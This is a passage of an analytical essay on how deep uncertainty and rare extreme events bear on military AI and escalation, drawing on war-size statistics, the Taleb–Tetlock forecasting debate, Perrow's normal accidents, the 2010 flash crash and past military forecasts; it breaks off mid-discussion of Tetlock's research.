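# Anticipating the Unforeseen Military Effects of AI, and How Deep Uncertainty Affects Escalation

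## Black swans, deep uncertainty and military AI: the basic terms

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, propose targets, plan operations and steer drones. Planners can foresee some of the consequences, such as faster targeting. Others may surprise everyone involved, and a few could be very large. For example, an officer might believe a false warning of attack, or two automated defences might react to each other before anyone in command understands what is happening. Economists, forecasters, strategists and computer scientists have written about such effects, and much of their disagreement concerns two questions. Can anyone anticipate rare and extreme effects of AI in war, or at least limit the harm? And does ignorance about what AI will do make states more likely to fight, or to fight harder? People discussing these questions use some terms loosely, beginning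 with "uncertainty".

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A fire insurer faces risk: it does not know which house will burn, but it can estimate from its records of many houses roughly how many will burn in a year. A general staff wondering how a rival will react to a new weapon faces uncertainty because it has no such records. Knight traced this kind of uncertainty to situations so nearly unique that nobody can group similar cases and count how they came out.

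Knight qualified the distinction in two ways. First, he said that people facing a one-off decision still turn their opinion into something like odds, a number of successes in a number of trials, and regard it as they would any other probability. If a commander puts the chance of a system failure at one in ten, a listener cannot tell from the figure alone whether it rests on a count of past failures or only on confidence. Second, he thought that even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped by almost any common feature. The same may be true of military AI failures, since each one could be new but still resemble the others in some ways.

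"Deep uncertainty" is a later and broader term. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), applied it to cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following: the model of how the main forces affect each other, the probabilities to put on the variables in that model, and the value of the possible outcomes. Suppose a navy is deciding whether to let software classify ships at sea. Its officers may disagree about the model, with some expecting faster classification to calm a crisis by leaving more time to think, and others expecting it to hurry the crisis because the other side speeds up too. They may not know the probability that the software will mistake a ferry for a warship in bad weather. And an ally whose ferries use those waters may consider a mistaken shot far worse than the navy does.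 Trials at sea would help estimate the software's error rate but would do little to resolve the disagreement with the ally over how bad a mistake would be.

Lempert and colleagues concluded that a policy tuned to one best guess may fail when something unexpected happens. They proposed looking for robust choices, which perform acceptably across many possible futures.

### Black swans, types and instances

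The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb popularized the term "black swan", which comes from Europeans' belief that all swans were white until they saw black ones in Australia. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) defines a black swan as an event that meets three conditions. It lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past points convincingly to its possibility, it has an extreme impact, and people afterwards concoct explanations that make it look predictable.

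Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer and the date, so a statement that something "was a black swan" is incomplete unless it specifies both. In the second edition's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb added a note that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but certainly not for the perpetrators. Nobody can predict their own black swans, since an event they had predicted would not be one. A military can sensibly ask, however, whether some procedure would change what it expects, so that an event that would have been a black swan for its staff no longer is.

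In war, expectations also affect events. Taleb argues that if American officials had thought the 2001 attack conceivable, airliners would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors, and something else might have happened instead. An enemy, unlike an earthquake, searches for gaps in the defender's expectations. A correct forecast of how an adversary will use AI can therefore become wrong once the defender acts on it. Many AI failures don't involve an enemy, though. If a program misreads radar returns, preparing for those errors does not lead it to make new ones in response.

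Taleb's second complaint is that people learn the precise and not the general. After the First World War, the French fortified the route the Germans had used to invade, and Hitler went around the fortifications. The French had expected the right type of event but prepared for the wrong instance. Here a *type* is a general way of failing, and an *instance* is one event of that type, with its place, time and consequences.

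A false alarm in 1983 shows why the difference between foreseeing a type of event and foreseeing a particular instance matters for machines. The political scientist Michael Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the Soviet early-warning system Oko signalled an incoming American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. Anyone who had worked with warning systems could have foreseen that sensors might report an attack that wasn't happening, but not the day or the officer on duty. Defences against this type of failure, such as a second sensor of another kind and a person with the standing to doubt the first sensor, do not depend on knowing those details.

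This makes anticipation look easier than it is, because a type can be as broad as one likes. A warning therefore deserves more credit the narrower it is. "The machine will make a mistake" is certain to come true but doesn't help an engineer decide what to test. It would be more useful to warn that software trained on simulated launches to detect attacks will misread a real event. That worry is realistic, since Horowitz points out that there have been too few real nuclear attacks to train such software on, so it would have to learn from simulations.

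### What a state can be uncertain about

A state may be unsure how its own AI will behave. In a paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) list the usual technical reasons: bias, a lack of transparency, and brittleness, meaning that a system that works well in familiar conditions can fail badly in unfamiliar ones. Another reason is automation bias, the tendency of users to accept a machine's output over other evidence or their own judgment. An officer who trusted the machine more than Petrov did might have passed on its false warning. Horowitz expects automation bias to be worst early in a technology's life, when users overrate a system and stop looking for errors. Later, they may distrust a system that has become better than its reputation.

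A state's tests of its own equipment cannot establish what an adversary's AI can do. A satellite photograph can show how many launchers stand in a field, but not how well their software aims.

The *interaction* between the two sides' systems is another source of uncertainty. Each side might understand its own system and have a fair estimate of the other's, and still not know what will happen when both react to each other within minutes. Neither can rehearse that alone. Equipment that serves both nuclear and non-nuclear purposes adds to the uncertainty. The United States, for example, uses the same early-warning satellites to detect both kinds of attack. A SIPRI paper describes a scenario in which a state uses AI in a cyberattack on a dual-use space system, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent had been attacked.

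### Escalation and stability

Escalation is a rise in the scope or intensity of a conflict. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) defined the risk of it as the probability and consequence of an enemy's answering one's actions with more intense force, or by extending the confrontation to new capabilities, targets or domains. Writers on the subject commonly sort escalation by intent:

- *Deliberate* escalation is intended, as when a state uses nuclear weapons to avoid losing a conventional war.
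- *Inadvertent* escalation follows from an intended act that crosses a line its author did not see. The cyberattack on the satellite would be a case.
- *Accidental* escalation follows from an act that the state did not intend at all, such as a launch through a malfunction or by an officer without authority.

AI makes one borderline case between deliberate and accidental escalation more important. Suppose a president orders a strike because software has wrongly reported incoming missiles. The escalation is deliberate if classified by intent, even though the president would not have ordered the strike with correct information. Chernavskikh and Palayer count "mistaken" actions as accidental, so they would classify the same strike as accidental. Studies that count escalation by type can therefore disagree solely because they classify such cases differently.

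Strategic stability is a situation in which neither side feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. Horowitz explains that war can still occur under it, but only because someone chooses to fight over a core interest. Between nuclear powers, stability depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Submarines and mobile launchers provide this ability because they are hard to find. But both sides also need to be confident in it, and they can lose that confidence even while the submarines are safe, because a government that suspects its rival is using AI to track them has a reason to fire early.

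### What militaries use AI for in 2026

"Military AI" covers many systems with little in common. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one system do not always apply to another, and they would rather drop the general term. Many of these systems are decision-support systems, which analyse information or propose actions and leave the decision to a person. The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir makes for the US military, merges streams of data and intelligence and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. A Pentagon official said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. That figure measures speed, not how many of the targets were the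 right ones. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* gives examples from other countries: Israel has used Lavender and Gospel for targeting, Ukraine has used another Palantir product to combine satellite images and classified intelligence, and Chinese researchers have used a model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations for planning.

Drones come next in scale. A defence source told the military intelligence publisher Janes (2026) that Ukraine had sent more than 10,000 Hornet munitions against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. An earlier CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that AI improved particular functions, such as recognising targets and navigating the last stretch, without making whole systems autonomous. Early warning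 has been slower to adopt AI. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing American systems as semi-automated and suggests that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. But Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the Pentagon was seeking AI to reduce confusion in missile defence.

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy shows how quickly its leaders want to adopt AI. Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed the main memorandum on 9 January 2026. It set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects" (Department of War, 2026). One develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to the department's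 three million personnel, and had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026). Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and created a board that can waive requirements not set in law. His stated reason was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

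That is a judgment under deep uncertainty, since nobody can estimate the probability of either risk well. It also bears on an argument for calm from Horowitz, who doubts that militaries would hand early warning to unreliable software because they test strictly and want their systems to work. His argument may well hold for nuclear weapons, which the unclassified memorandum does not mention. For other weapons it looks weaker than it did before January, and operators who receive a new model every few months have little time to learn where the last one failed.

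### The two questions

The question about anticipation is whether any of four practices helps a military expect rare and extreme effects of AI that it would otherwise have missed, or suffer less when they come. The practices are forecasting, scenario planning (testing plans against a few contrasting futures), red-teaming of assumptions (assigning people to attack the premises of a plan), and permanent foresight offices. Good evidence that a practice helps a military anticipate instances would be dated predictions with probabilities, numerous enough to score, that did better than a simple rule such as "no change". Good evidence that it helps with types would be a written warning from before the event that was narrow enough to act on and came from a short list, since a staff that names a thousand dangers will probably have named the one that occurs.

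Reduced harm is harder to establish, because successful prevention leaves little evidence. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb imagines a legislator who makes airlines lock their cockpit doors from 10 September 2001. The attacks of 11 September never take place, and the public remembers only the expense. The best evidence would come from comparing groups that used a method with similar groups that did not.

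The question about escalation is whether deep uncertainty about AI makes a dispute between states more likely to become a war, or a war more likely to grow in intensity or scope. Ideally, one would answer it by comparing disputes that differ only in how much the parties know about the AI involved. The effects of uncertainty also have to be separated from the effects of AI itself. A system that everyone knew could find submarines would threaten strategic stability without any uncertainty. The direction of the effect is also unclear. Horowitz takes seriously the possibility that leaders who are aware of the dangers will become more cautious. CNAS (2024) observed that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation, so if uncertainty does start wars, it probably does so mostly through leaders who choose to fight on bad information. Horowitz writes that the use of AI in the nuclear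 domain is at too early a stage for an empirical assessment. Evidence has to come indirectly, from mathematical models, war games, simulations and near misses.

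## Why rare and extreme events resist prediction

Wars differ so much in size that even a long record of past wars is a poor guide to the worst case. Fire insurers can rely on past records because their total claims are much the same from one year to the next. Machines that react to each other add a further problem, because they can fail in ways that have never happened before.

### How the sizes of wars are distributed

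In the 1940s the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed that the sizes of wars roughly follow a power law. In its simplest form, the chance that a war above some minimum size m turns out larger than x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

where X is the size of the war and a determines how quickly large wars become rare. Take a = 0.5. The chance that a war exceeds a hundred times the minimum is then (1/100)^0.5, or one in ten, and the chance that it exceeds ten thousand times the minimum is one in a hundred. If the minimum is 1,000 deaths, one war in ten kills more than 100,000 people and one in a hundred kills more than 10 million. Human heights behave nothing like this, since nobody has ever been even twice as tall as the average adult.

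With a = 0.5, the mean size of a war is infinite. Wars a hundred times deadlier are only ten times rarer, so each hundredfold step up in size adds ten times as much to the mean as the step before, and the sum grows without limit. The mean is infinite for any a of 1 or less. An actual list of wars always has a finite average, but that average depends mostly on the largest war in the list and jumps when a larger one occurs. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up most of the total.

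Real wars seem to be close to this case. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates results first published in 2018 on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A power law with a at about 0.53 fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. (Clauset gives 1.53, which is the exponent of the distribution's density, a + 1.) *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses a longer and rougher record of 565 conflicts over two thousand years, including civil wars and civilian deaths. Its shape parameter of about 1.5 is 1/a, so a is about 0.67. Both values are well below 1, but the difference matters for the largest wars. The chance that a war above the threshold exceeds it a thousandfold is about one in 39 on Clauset's estimate and one in 100 on Cirillo and Taleb's.

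No war can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb used the world's population as an upper limit on deaths to calculate a "shadow mean", the average that their fitted curve implies under that limit. It was roughly two to three times the average of the recorded wars, depending on the minimum size of war they counted. The historical average is therefore probably an underestimate of how deadly wars are, because the worst war that could happen is most likely not in the record.

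Escalation helps explain why wars have fat tails. A war can become large by starting with intense fighting, lasting a long time or escalating. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examined yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and found that large wars mostly became large by escalating. Each further year of fighting carried about a 10% risk that the annual toll would roughly double, and about a 1% risk that it would grow tenfold or more. These increases multiply, so a few years of escalation in a row can turn a minor war into an enormous one. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but the study found no such tendency in large wars between states. This contrast is less certain than the general pattern because yearly figures were available for only 22 interstate conflicts.

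They also simulated civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria. Most of the simulated wars killed between 1,000 and 1,000,000 people, a range too wide to plan around. Their simulations matched the sizes of past interstate wars most closely when the fighting could escalate or subside twice in each simulated year instead of once. If AI speeds up escalation, it could make the largest wars more likely without making wars more frequent, but nobody has the data to check this.

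### Whether war is declining

The absence of a world war since 1945 could be luck, though many scholars see this "long peace" as a real decline of war. Clauset simulated alternative histories by keeping the dates of the 95 wars in the historical list and repeatedly drawing their sizes at random from it. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the one since 1940. In the same model, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War in any given century is 43%, and the long peace would have to last about another hundred years before luck could be ruled out by the usual statistical standard. Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion from the gaps between wars. Wars that killed at least 5 million people have come about 93 years apart on average, but so irregularly that a few quiet decades are no evidence of change.

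In *On the Decline of War*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) changed Clauset's test by measuring deaths per 100,000 of world population, moving the possible turning point from 1945 to 1950, and including civil wars. With all three changes, they could reject the hypothesis that nothing had changed. They also complained that Cirillo and Taleb had not shared their data with other researchers, and that a good fit to two thousand years of wars could easily hide a change in the last few decades. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) found 1950 to be the most likely turning point. They used the same kind of interstate data as Clauset but modelled wars of all sizes, not only the largest. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports that the risk of dying in battle falls from 1947, but that the absolute sizes of wars do not. Mathematicians at the University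 of York dated a change for the better to the previous 30 years.

Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. Spagat and van Weezel accept that their result does not refute Clauset's, since an average person's risk of dying in a war may have fallen while the distribution of absolute war sizes stayed the same. For someone worried about catastrophe, the upper end of that distribution matters most, and the data there are consistent with almost any claim. Spagat and van Weezel point out that the data would also be consistent with wars of more than 5 million battle deaths having become almost impossible since 1945. Everyone in the debate thinks a huge war is possible, but they disagree about how small the probability is, and the list of past wars is probably too short to settle it.

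### What a run of quiet years can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Suppose the chance of nuclear use is p every year, independent of other years. The chance of n years without it is then (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At that 5% threshold, 81 years without nuclear use don't rule out an annual chance as high as about 3.7%.

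The 81-year record is compatible with an annual nuclear war risk of 3.7%, which would mean a nearly one-in-three chance of nuclear war within a decade. It is also compatible with an annual risk of one in ten thousand. People can therefore cite the same record to argue that deterrence works or that the world has been lucky.

The calculation also assumes that the annual risk is constant and that years are independent, and both assumptions are doubtful. The risk was surely higher in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, than in a quiet month of the 1990s, and one crisis can lead to another. For military AI, a constant rate is even less plausible, and there are very few years of data. After three years without a disaster, the upper bound from the exact formula is still an annual rate of 63%. A force that installs a new model every few months also partly restarts the count each time.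 Counting uses instead of years helps with common errors, since 3,000 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about one in a thousand. But that bound holds only for conditions like those of the trials, which are unlikely to include a nuclear crisis.

Spagat and van Weezel show how a serious risk can stay hidden. Of 362 wars between the early nineteenth century and 1945, two (about 0.6%) were at least as large as the First World War. If that rate still holds, there is about a one in three chance that 200 wars will pass without another of that size.

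Even banks, which have price data for every trading day, struggle to check their estimates of extreme losses. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) reports simulations in which standard tests, given up to two years of data, had little power to detect a model that underestimated the worst losses. A sample that short contains only a handful of extreme losses. More data helps, but the market may change while banks collect it.

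### Taleb and Tetlock

When past data can't reveal the chance of a catastrophe, one alternative is to ask skilled forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has shown in forecasting tournaments that some people are consistently better than others at putting probabilities on political events. Taleb does not think this helps with extreme risks. The abstract of Taleb and Tetlock's 2013 paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, separates bets with a yes-or-no payoff from real exposures, whose size varies. The two later fell out over what follows from this distinction.

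In Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, a trader expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. His boss is furious. The trader sees no contradiction, because a rise is likely but would be small, whereas a fall is unlikely but could be enormous. In the same way, a forecaster can be right about whether a war will pass some threshold and still have no idea how much harm to expect. For a threshold K, the expected loss from events above it is

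K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(x) dx, taken from K to infinity

where P(x) is the chance that the loss exceeds x. A yes-or-no forecast supplies the first term. With thin tails the second is small in comparison, but with fat tails it can be much larger than the first.

Suppose that forecasters correctly put the chance of a war killing more than 10,000 people at 5%. If the tail exponent a is 0.5, half of such wars kill fewer than 40,000 people, but the average toll across all such wars, with deaths capped at eight billion, is about 18 million. If a is 0.67, the average is less than 3 million. The expected loss therefore differs more than sixfold between the two cases, even though the 5% forecast is equally good in both.

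Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that they never meant their tournaments to measure extreme risks. American intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would soon be resolved, so the organisers chose events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance. Tetlock and his colleagues see their work and Taleb's as complementary. A government has to decide how readily to sound an alarm, which is Taleb's concern, and it also needs analysts who can tell real threats from false ones. In their illustration, ordinary forecasters who catch half of the real threats raise false alarms in 31% of harmless cases, while the best forecasters who catch the same share do so in 16%.

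That advantage shrinks for a government that wants to catch almost every threat. On the same curves, catching 99% of threats means false alarms in 96% of harmless cases for ordinary forecasters and 90% for the best. People who fear a catastrophe will want a catch rate near that level, where skill helps least.

Tetlock and colleagues make a better argument, which is that precautions cost too much for anyone to prepare for every imaginable disaster. Choosing which disasters to prepare for requires judging which are more likely, even if nobody states a number, so it is better to judge well. They ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%.

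Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, replied by asking whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision. It probably would not, but a tenfold change could. They also pointed out that when tails are fat, a small error in a probability becomes a large error in size. With a tail exponent of a = 0.5, the size that a war has a 1% chance of exceeding is 10,000 times the minimum. If the correct probability was 0.5%, the size is 40,000 times the minimum. They conclude that forecasts of extreme events in war "are not compatible with probability theory". That goes too far, because the chance that a war kills more than ten million people is well defined even if the mean is infinite, and Cirillo and Taleb themselves estimated how often such wars occur. But Taleb is right that a good record on ordinary yes-or-no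 questions is no evidence of skill at estimating expected losses.

Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, but say nobody knows how quickly. The decline is hard to measure. According to *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025), forecasts can be well calibrated overall, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and still be unreliable for extremes. Scoring forecasters only on the disasters that did happen doesn't work either, because it rewards whoever always predicts disaster. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) gets around the shortage of real disasters by having AI models forecast events in simulated worlds. Over longer periods, the models underestimated how far things could go, setting the upper end of their ranges too low.

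### Accidents in interacting systems

People can only assign a probability to an event they have thought of. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will produce accidents nobody had thought of, however carefully people run them, because of two properties. The first is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in sequences that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, in which there is no slack between the parts, so a problem in one spreads before anyone can step in.

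Perrow's main example was the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes shut after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed that it had closed. Their instruments suggested that there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was small and had an ordinary explanation, but nobody had imagined them happening together.

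Perrow argued that adding safety devices does not necessarily help, because each device is another part that can interact with the others. He also saw a contradiction in managing such systems, since tight coupling requires drilled responses under central control, while complex interaction requires people on the spot who are free to improvise.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations manage both. They studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and found few serious accidents where Perrow's theory would predict them. These organisations duplicate checks, train constantly and reward people for reporting their own mistakes. They also let authority shift when needed. The captain commands the carrier, but a junior sailor who sees something wrong on the flight deck can stop a landing. The researchers'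 account became known as high-reliability theory. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. The safety record was good, but he found enough close calls to side mostly with Perrow.

A good safety record does little to show which of the two theories is right, for the same reasons that apply to nuclear war, and because Perrow claimed only that such accidents are inevitable, not frequent. But high-reliability methods do seem to depend on practice. An aircraft carrier's crew handles landings day after day and sees many small errors before a large one. A military could learn about its own AI in this way if it used the same version for long enough, but it can't practise with an enemy's AI, so Perrow's pessimism is more convincing for encounters between two sides' systems.

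### The flash crash of 2010

The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 is an example of what can happen when automated systems from rival organisations react to each other. Share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour that afternoon. The market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already falling, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. Within minutes these firms were rapidly passing the same contracts back and forth, largely among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's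 program sold faster. Other buyers withdrew, and between 2:41 and 2:45 the price fell by more than 5%.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. But the disorder had spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs had shut themselves off because prices were moving too fast, and the only offers left for some shares were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back near normal by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

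Most of the programs did roughly what their designers intended, and no firm had built one to crash the market. A rule that ties sales to volume is sensible when high volume means many willing buyers, but dangerous when the volume comes from other programs trading contracts with each other. Testing the fund's program alone would not have revealed this danger.

Years later, people still disagreed about what caused the 2010 flash crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house near London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, but how much his orders contributed is still disputed. In 2017 Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not trigger it.

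### What this means for types and instances

The exchange had designed its five-second pause to keep automatic sell orders from setting each other off. Its engineers did not know about the fund's program and had no forecast for 6 May, but the pause stopped the fall in futures because they had foreseen that type of failure. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) tries to do something similar for war by outlining six scenarios in which AI in or around nuclear weapons makes escalation more likely. A staff could check its systems against all six, but it could not use the statistics of war to predict when any of them would happen or how many people would die.

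Defending against one type of extreme event can also create another, which fits Perrow's argument that safety measures can themselves cause accidents. After 2010, American regulators introduced price limits that halt trading in individual shares. On 24 August 2015, those limits triggered nearly 1,300 halts, which made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares.

No one can pause both sides in a war the way a stock exchange can pause trading, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. This is one reason some strategists fear a "flash war". Even without forecasting a particular incident, a navy can look for places where its software would react to an adversary's software faster than an officer could follow, and build in a delay. But an incoming missile may get through during the delay, so the navy has to make some judgment of probability when it decides how long the delay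 should be.

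## How well past forecasts of military technology and war have done

Forecasters have often correctly predicted which weapons engineers would be able to build, but they have been less accurate about how those weapons would affect a war. Few people have checked either kind of forecast systematically. Old predictions are often too vague to score, and the foundation Open Philanthropy points out that even a precise one can be hard to check if the data are secret or nobody collects them reliably any more.

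### Forecasts of military technology

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), by two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, is one of the few checks on long-range military forecasts. Kott and Perconti searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described war in 2020 and kept five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army planning project, and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. They excluded forecasts about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, forecasts about purely naval and air systems, and anything too vague to judge. That left 81 forecasts, such as that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions or that robotic vehicles would work as scouts.

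Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if someone in any technologically developed country had built a system and qualified it in tests, put it on sale, or used it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons fired at targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50. An older study by Richard Albright had found a similar split in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computing and communications came true, compared with less than half of the rest. Albright argued that forecasters had a trend to follow in computing because computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967.

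The score of 0.76 is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to forecast military AI, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Nearly all the statements are that something will exist, so the score is roughly the share of a 1990s wish list that engineers later built. The list also includes forecasts that nearly contradict each other. One is that lasers on combat aircraft will shoot down other aircraft, and another is that laser weapons will not be available on aircraft or ground vehicles. Kott and Perconti also turned hedged forecasts ("it is possible, if research succeeds") into flat assertions, so their score doesn't measure whether the forecasters were appropriately confident.

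The result also depends heavily on the test. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology had arrived by 2020. A 2013 study that they cite required the event to happen close to the predicted year, and found only 14% of technology forecasts successful at horizons over ten years. The looser test is reasonable for deciding what to research, which is the use they recommended when they repeated their figure for NATO in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025).

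They acknowledge two larger gaps in how their study covers surprises. They did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, although they warn that missing one could mean a "catastrophic surprise". They also left out effects on war, because they wanted to measure technical progress separately from politics. A forecaster could therefore get full marks for predicting a weapon while being completely wrong about how armies would use it.

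### Bloch and the trenches

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway magnate, started from weapons that armies already had and tried to work out what they would do in a war. In a six-volume study that appeared in Russian in 1898, he argued that magazine rifles, smokeless powder and quick-firing artillery had made it nearly impossible to attack entrenched troops across open ground. "The spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle," he told the British journalist W. T. Stead. He expected that neither side would be able to win decisively, and that the war would drag on until food, credit and political order gave out.

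By the end of 1914 trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland, and the war ended with revolutions in Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. Bloch expected economies to break down sooner than they did, and he wrongly hoped that governments would see they could not gain from a great war and so would not start one. Still, his forecast is about as good a written warning about a type of war as one could ask for, and it was specific enough for a general staff to act on.

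Europe's generals had plenty of information about modern war, but they didn't plan around Bloch's conclusions. He lectured at the Royal United Service Institution in London in 1901, and officers there argued with him. The historian Michael Howard, in *Men against Fire* (1984), describes how closely European staffs studied the wars in South Africa and Manchuria. They knew what modern fire did to attacking infantry. But in Manchuria, Japanese infantry had taken entrenched positions with terrible losses, and Japan had won. Many officers concluded that well-led troops with enough spirit could do the same in Europe. Germany also badly needed a quick victory to be possible, because it expected to face France and Russia at once.

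So the knowledge was available but wasn't used. A more accurate forecast would probably have changed little, because the staffs already had an answer to it. It would have been more useful to make someone work out what would happen to the war plan if Bloch was right. In fairness to the generals, Bloch is famous because he was right. Many other people wrote about the next war in those years, and an officer in 1900 had no record of past forecasts to help him pick Bloch out.

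### Small drones in Ukraine

Three of Kott and Perconti's five sources predicted swarms of armed drones that could destroy numerous ground targets. The idea was in print by 2000, yet small drones still surprised most armies after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The drones that mattered most were mainly quadcopters and racing drones made from hobby parts, often for a few hundred dollars, rather than purpose-built swarms. Each carried a grenade or an anti-tank warhead, and a person steered it by video. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute estimated that such drones accounted for 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

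None of the elements of drone warfare in Ukraine was new. Islamic State had dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Azerbaijan had used larger drones very effectively against Armenian forces in 2020. T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, had argued by 2014 that small, cheap and numerous weapons would beat a few excellent ones. But serious scholars disagreed. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, which Antonio Calcara and colleagues published in 2022, argued from earlier conflicts that drones remained vulnerable to air defences and jamming. This was a fair conclusion about the larger drones in those conflicts, and Ukraine's large Turkish drones became much less useful once Russia had organised its air defences.

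Some of the knowledge needed to forecast the effect of small drones was missing. That effect depended on a combination of conditions: neither air force controlled the sky over the front, Ukraine was short of artillery shells, Chinese factories could supply parts in enormous numbers, and soldiers and volunteers changed their designs every few weeks. Testing one drone on a range would have revealed none of this. Armies also failed to act on what was known, since those that had watched the fighting in 2020 could have bought more jammers and cheap drones than they did. But a planner in 2021 who had read everything about small drones could still have missed the effect they would have when these conditions combined. Military AI is likely to pose the same difficulty, because it too enters a war through many separate systems.

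### From expert judgment to superforecasters

Neither Bloch nor Hammes gave probabilities for their predictions, so nobody can judge whether their confidence was justified. In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts with probabilities attached. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he gathered about 82,000 from 284 specialists, on questions such as whether a ruling party would keep power, mostly one to five years ahead. Specialists were barely more accurate in their own fields than people from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past frequencies. Accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead. Those who combined many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big idea. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain that reviewers exaggerated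 how badly the experts did, since the 2005 study did not find that they forecast only as well as chimpanzees throwing darts.

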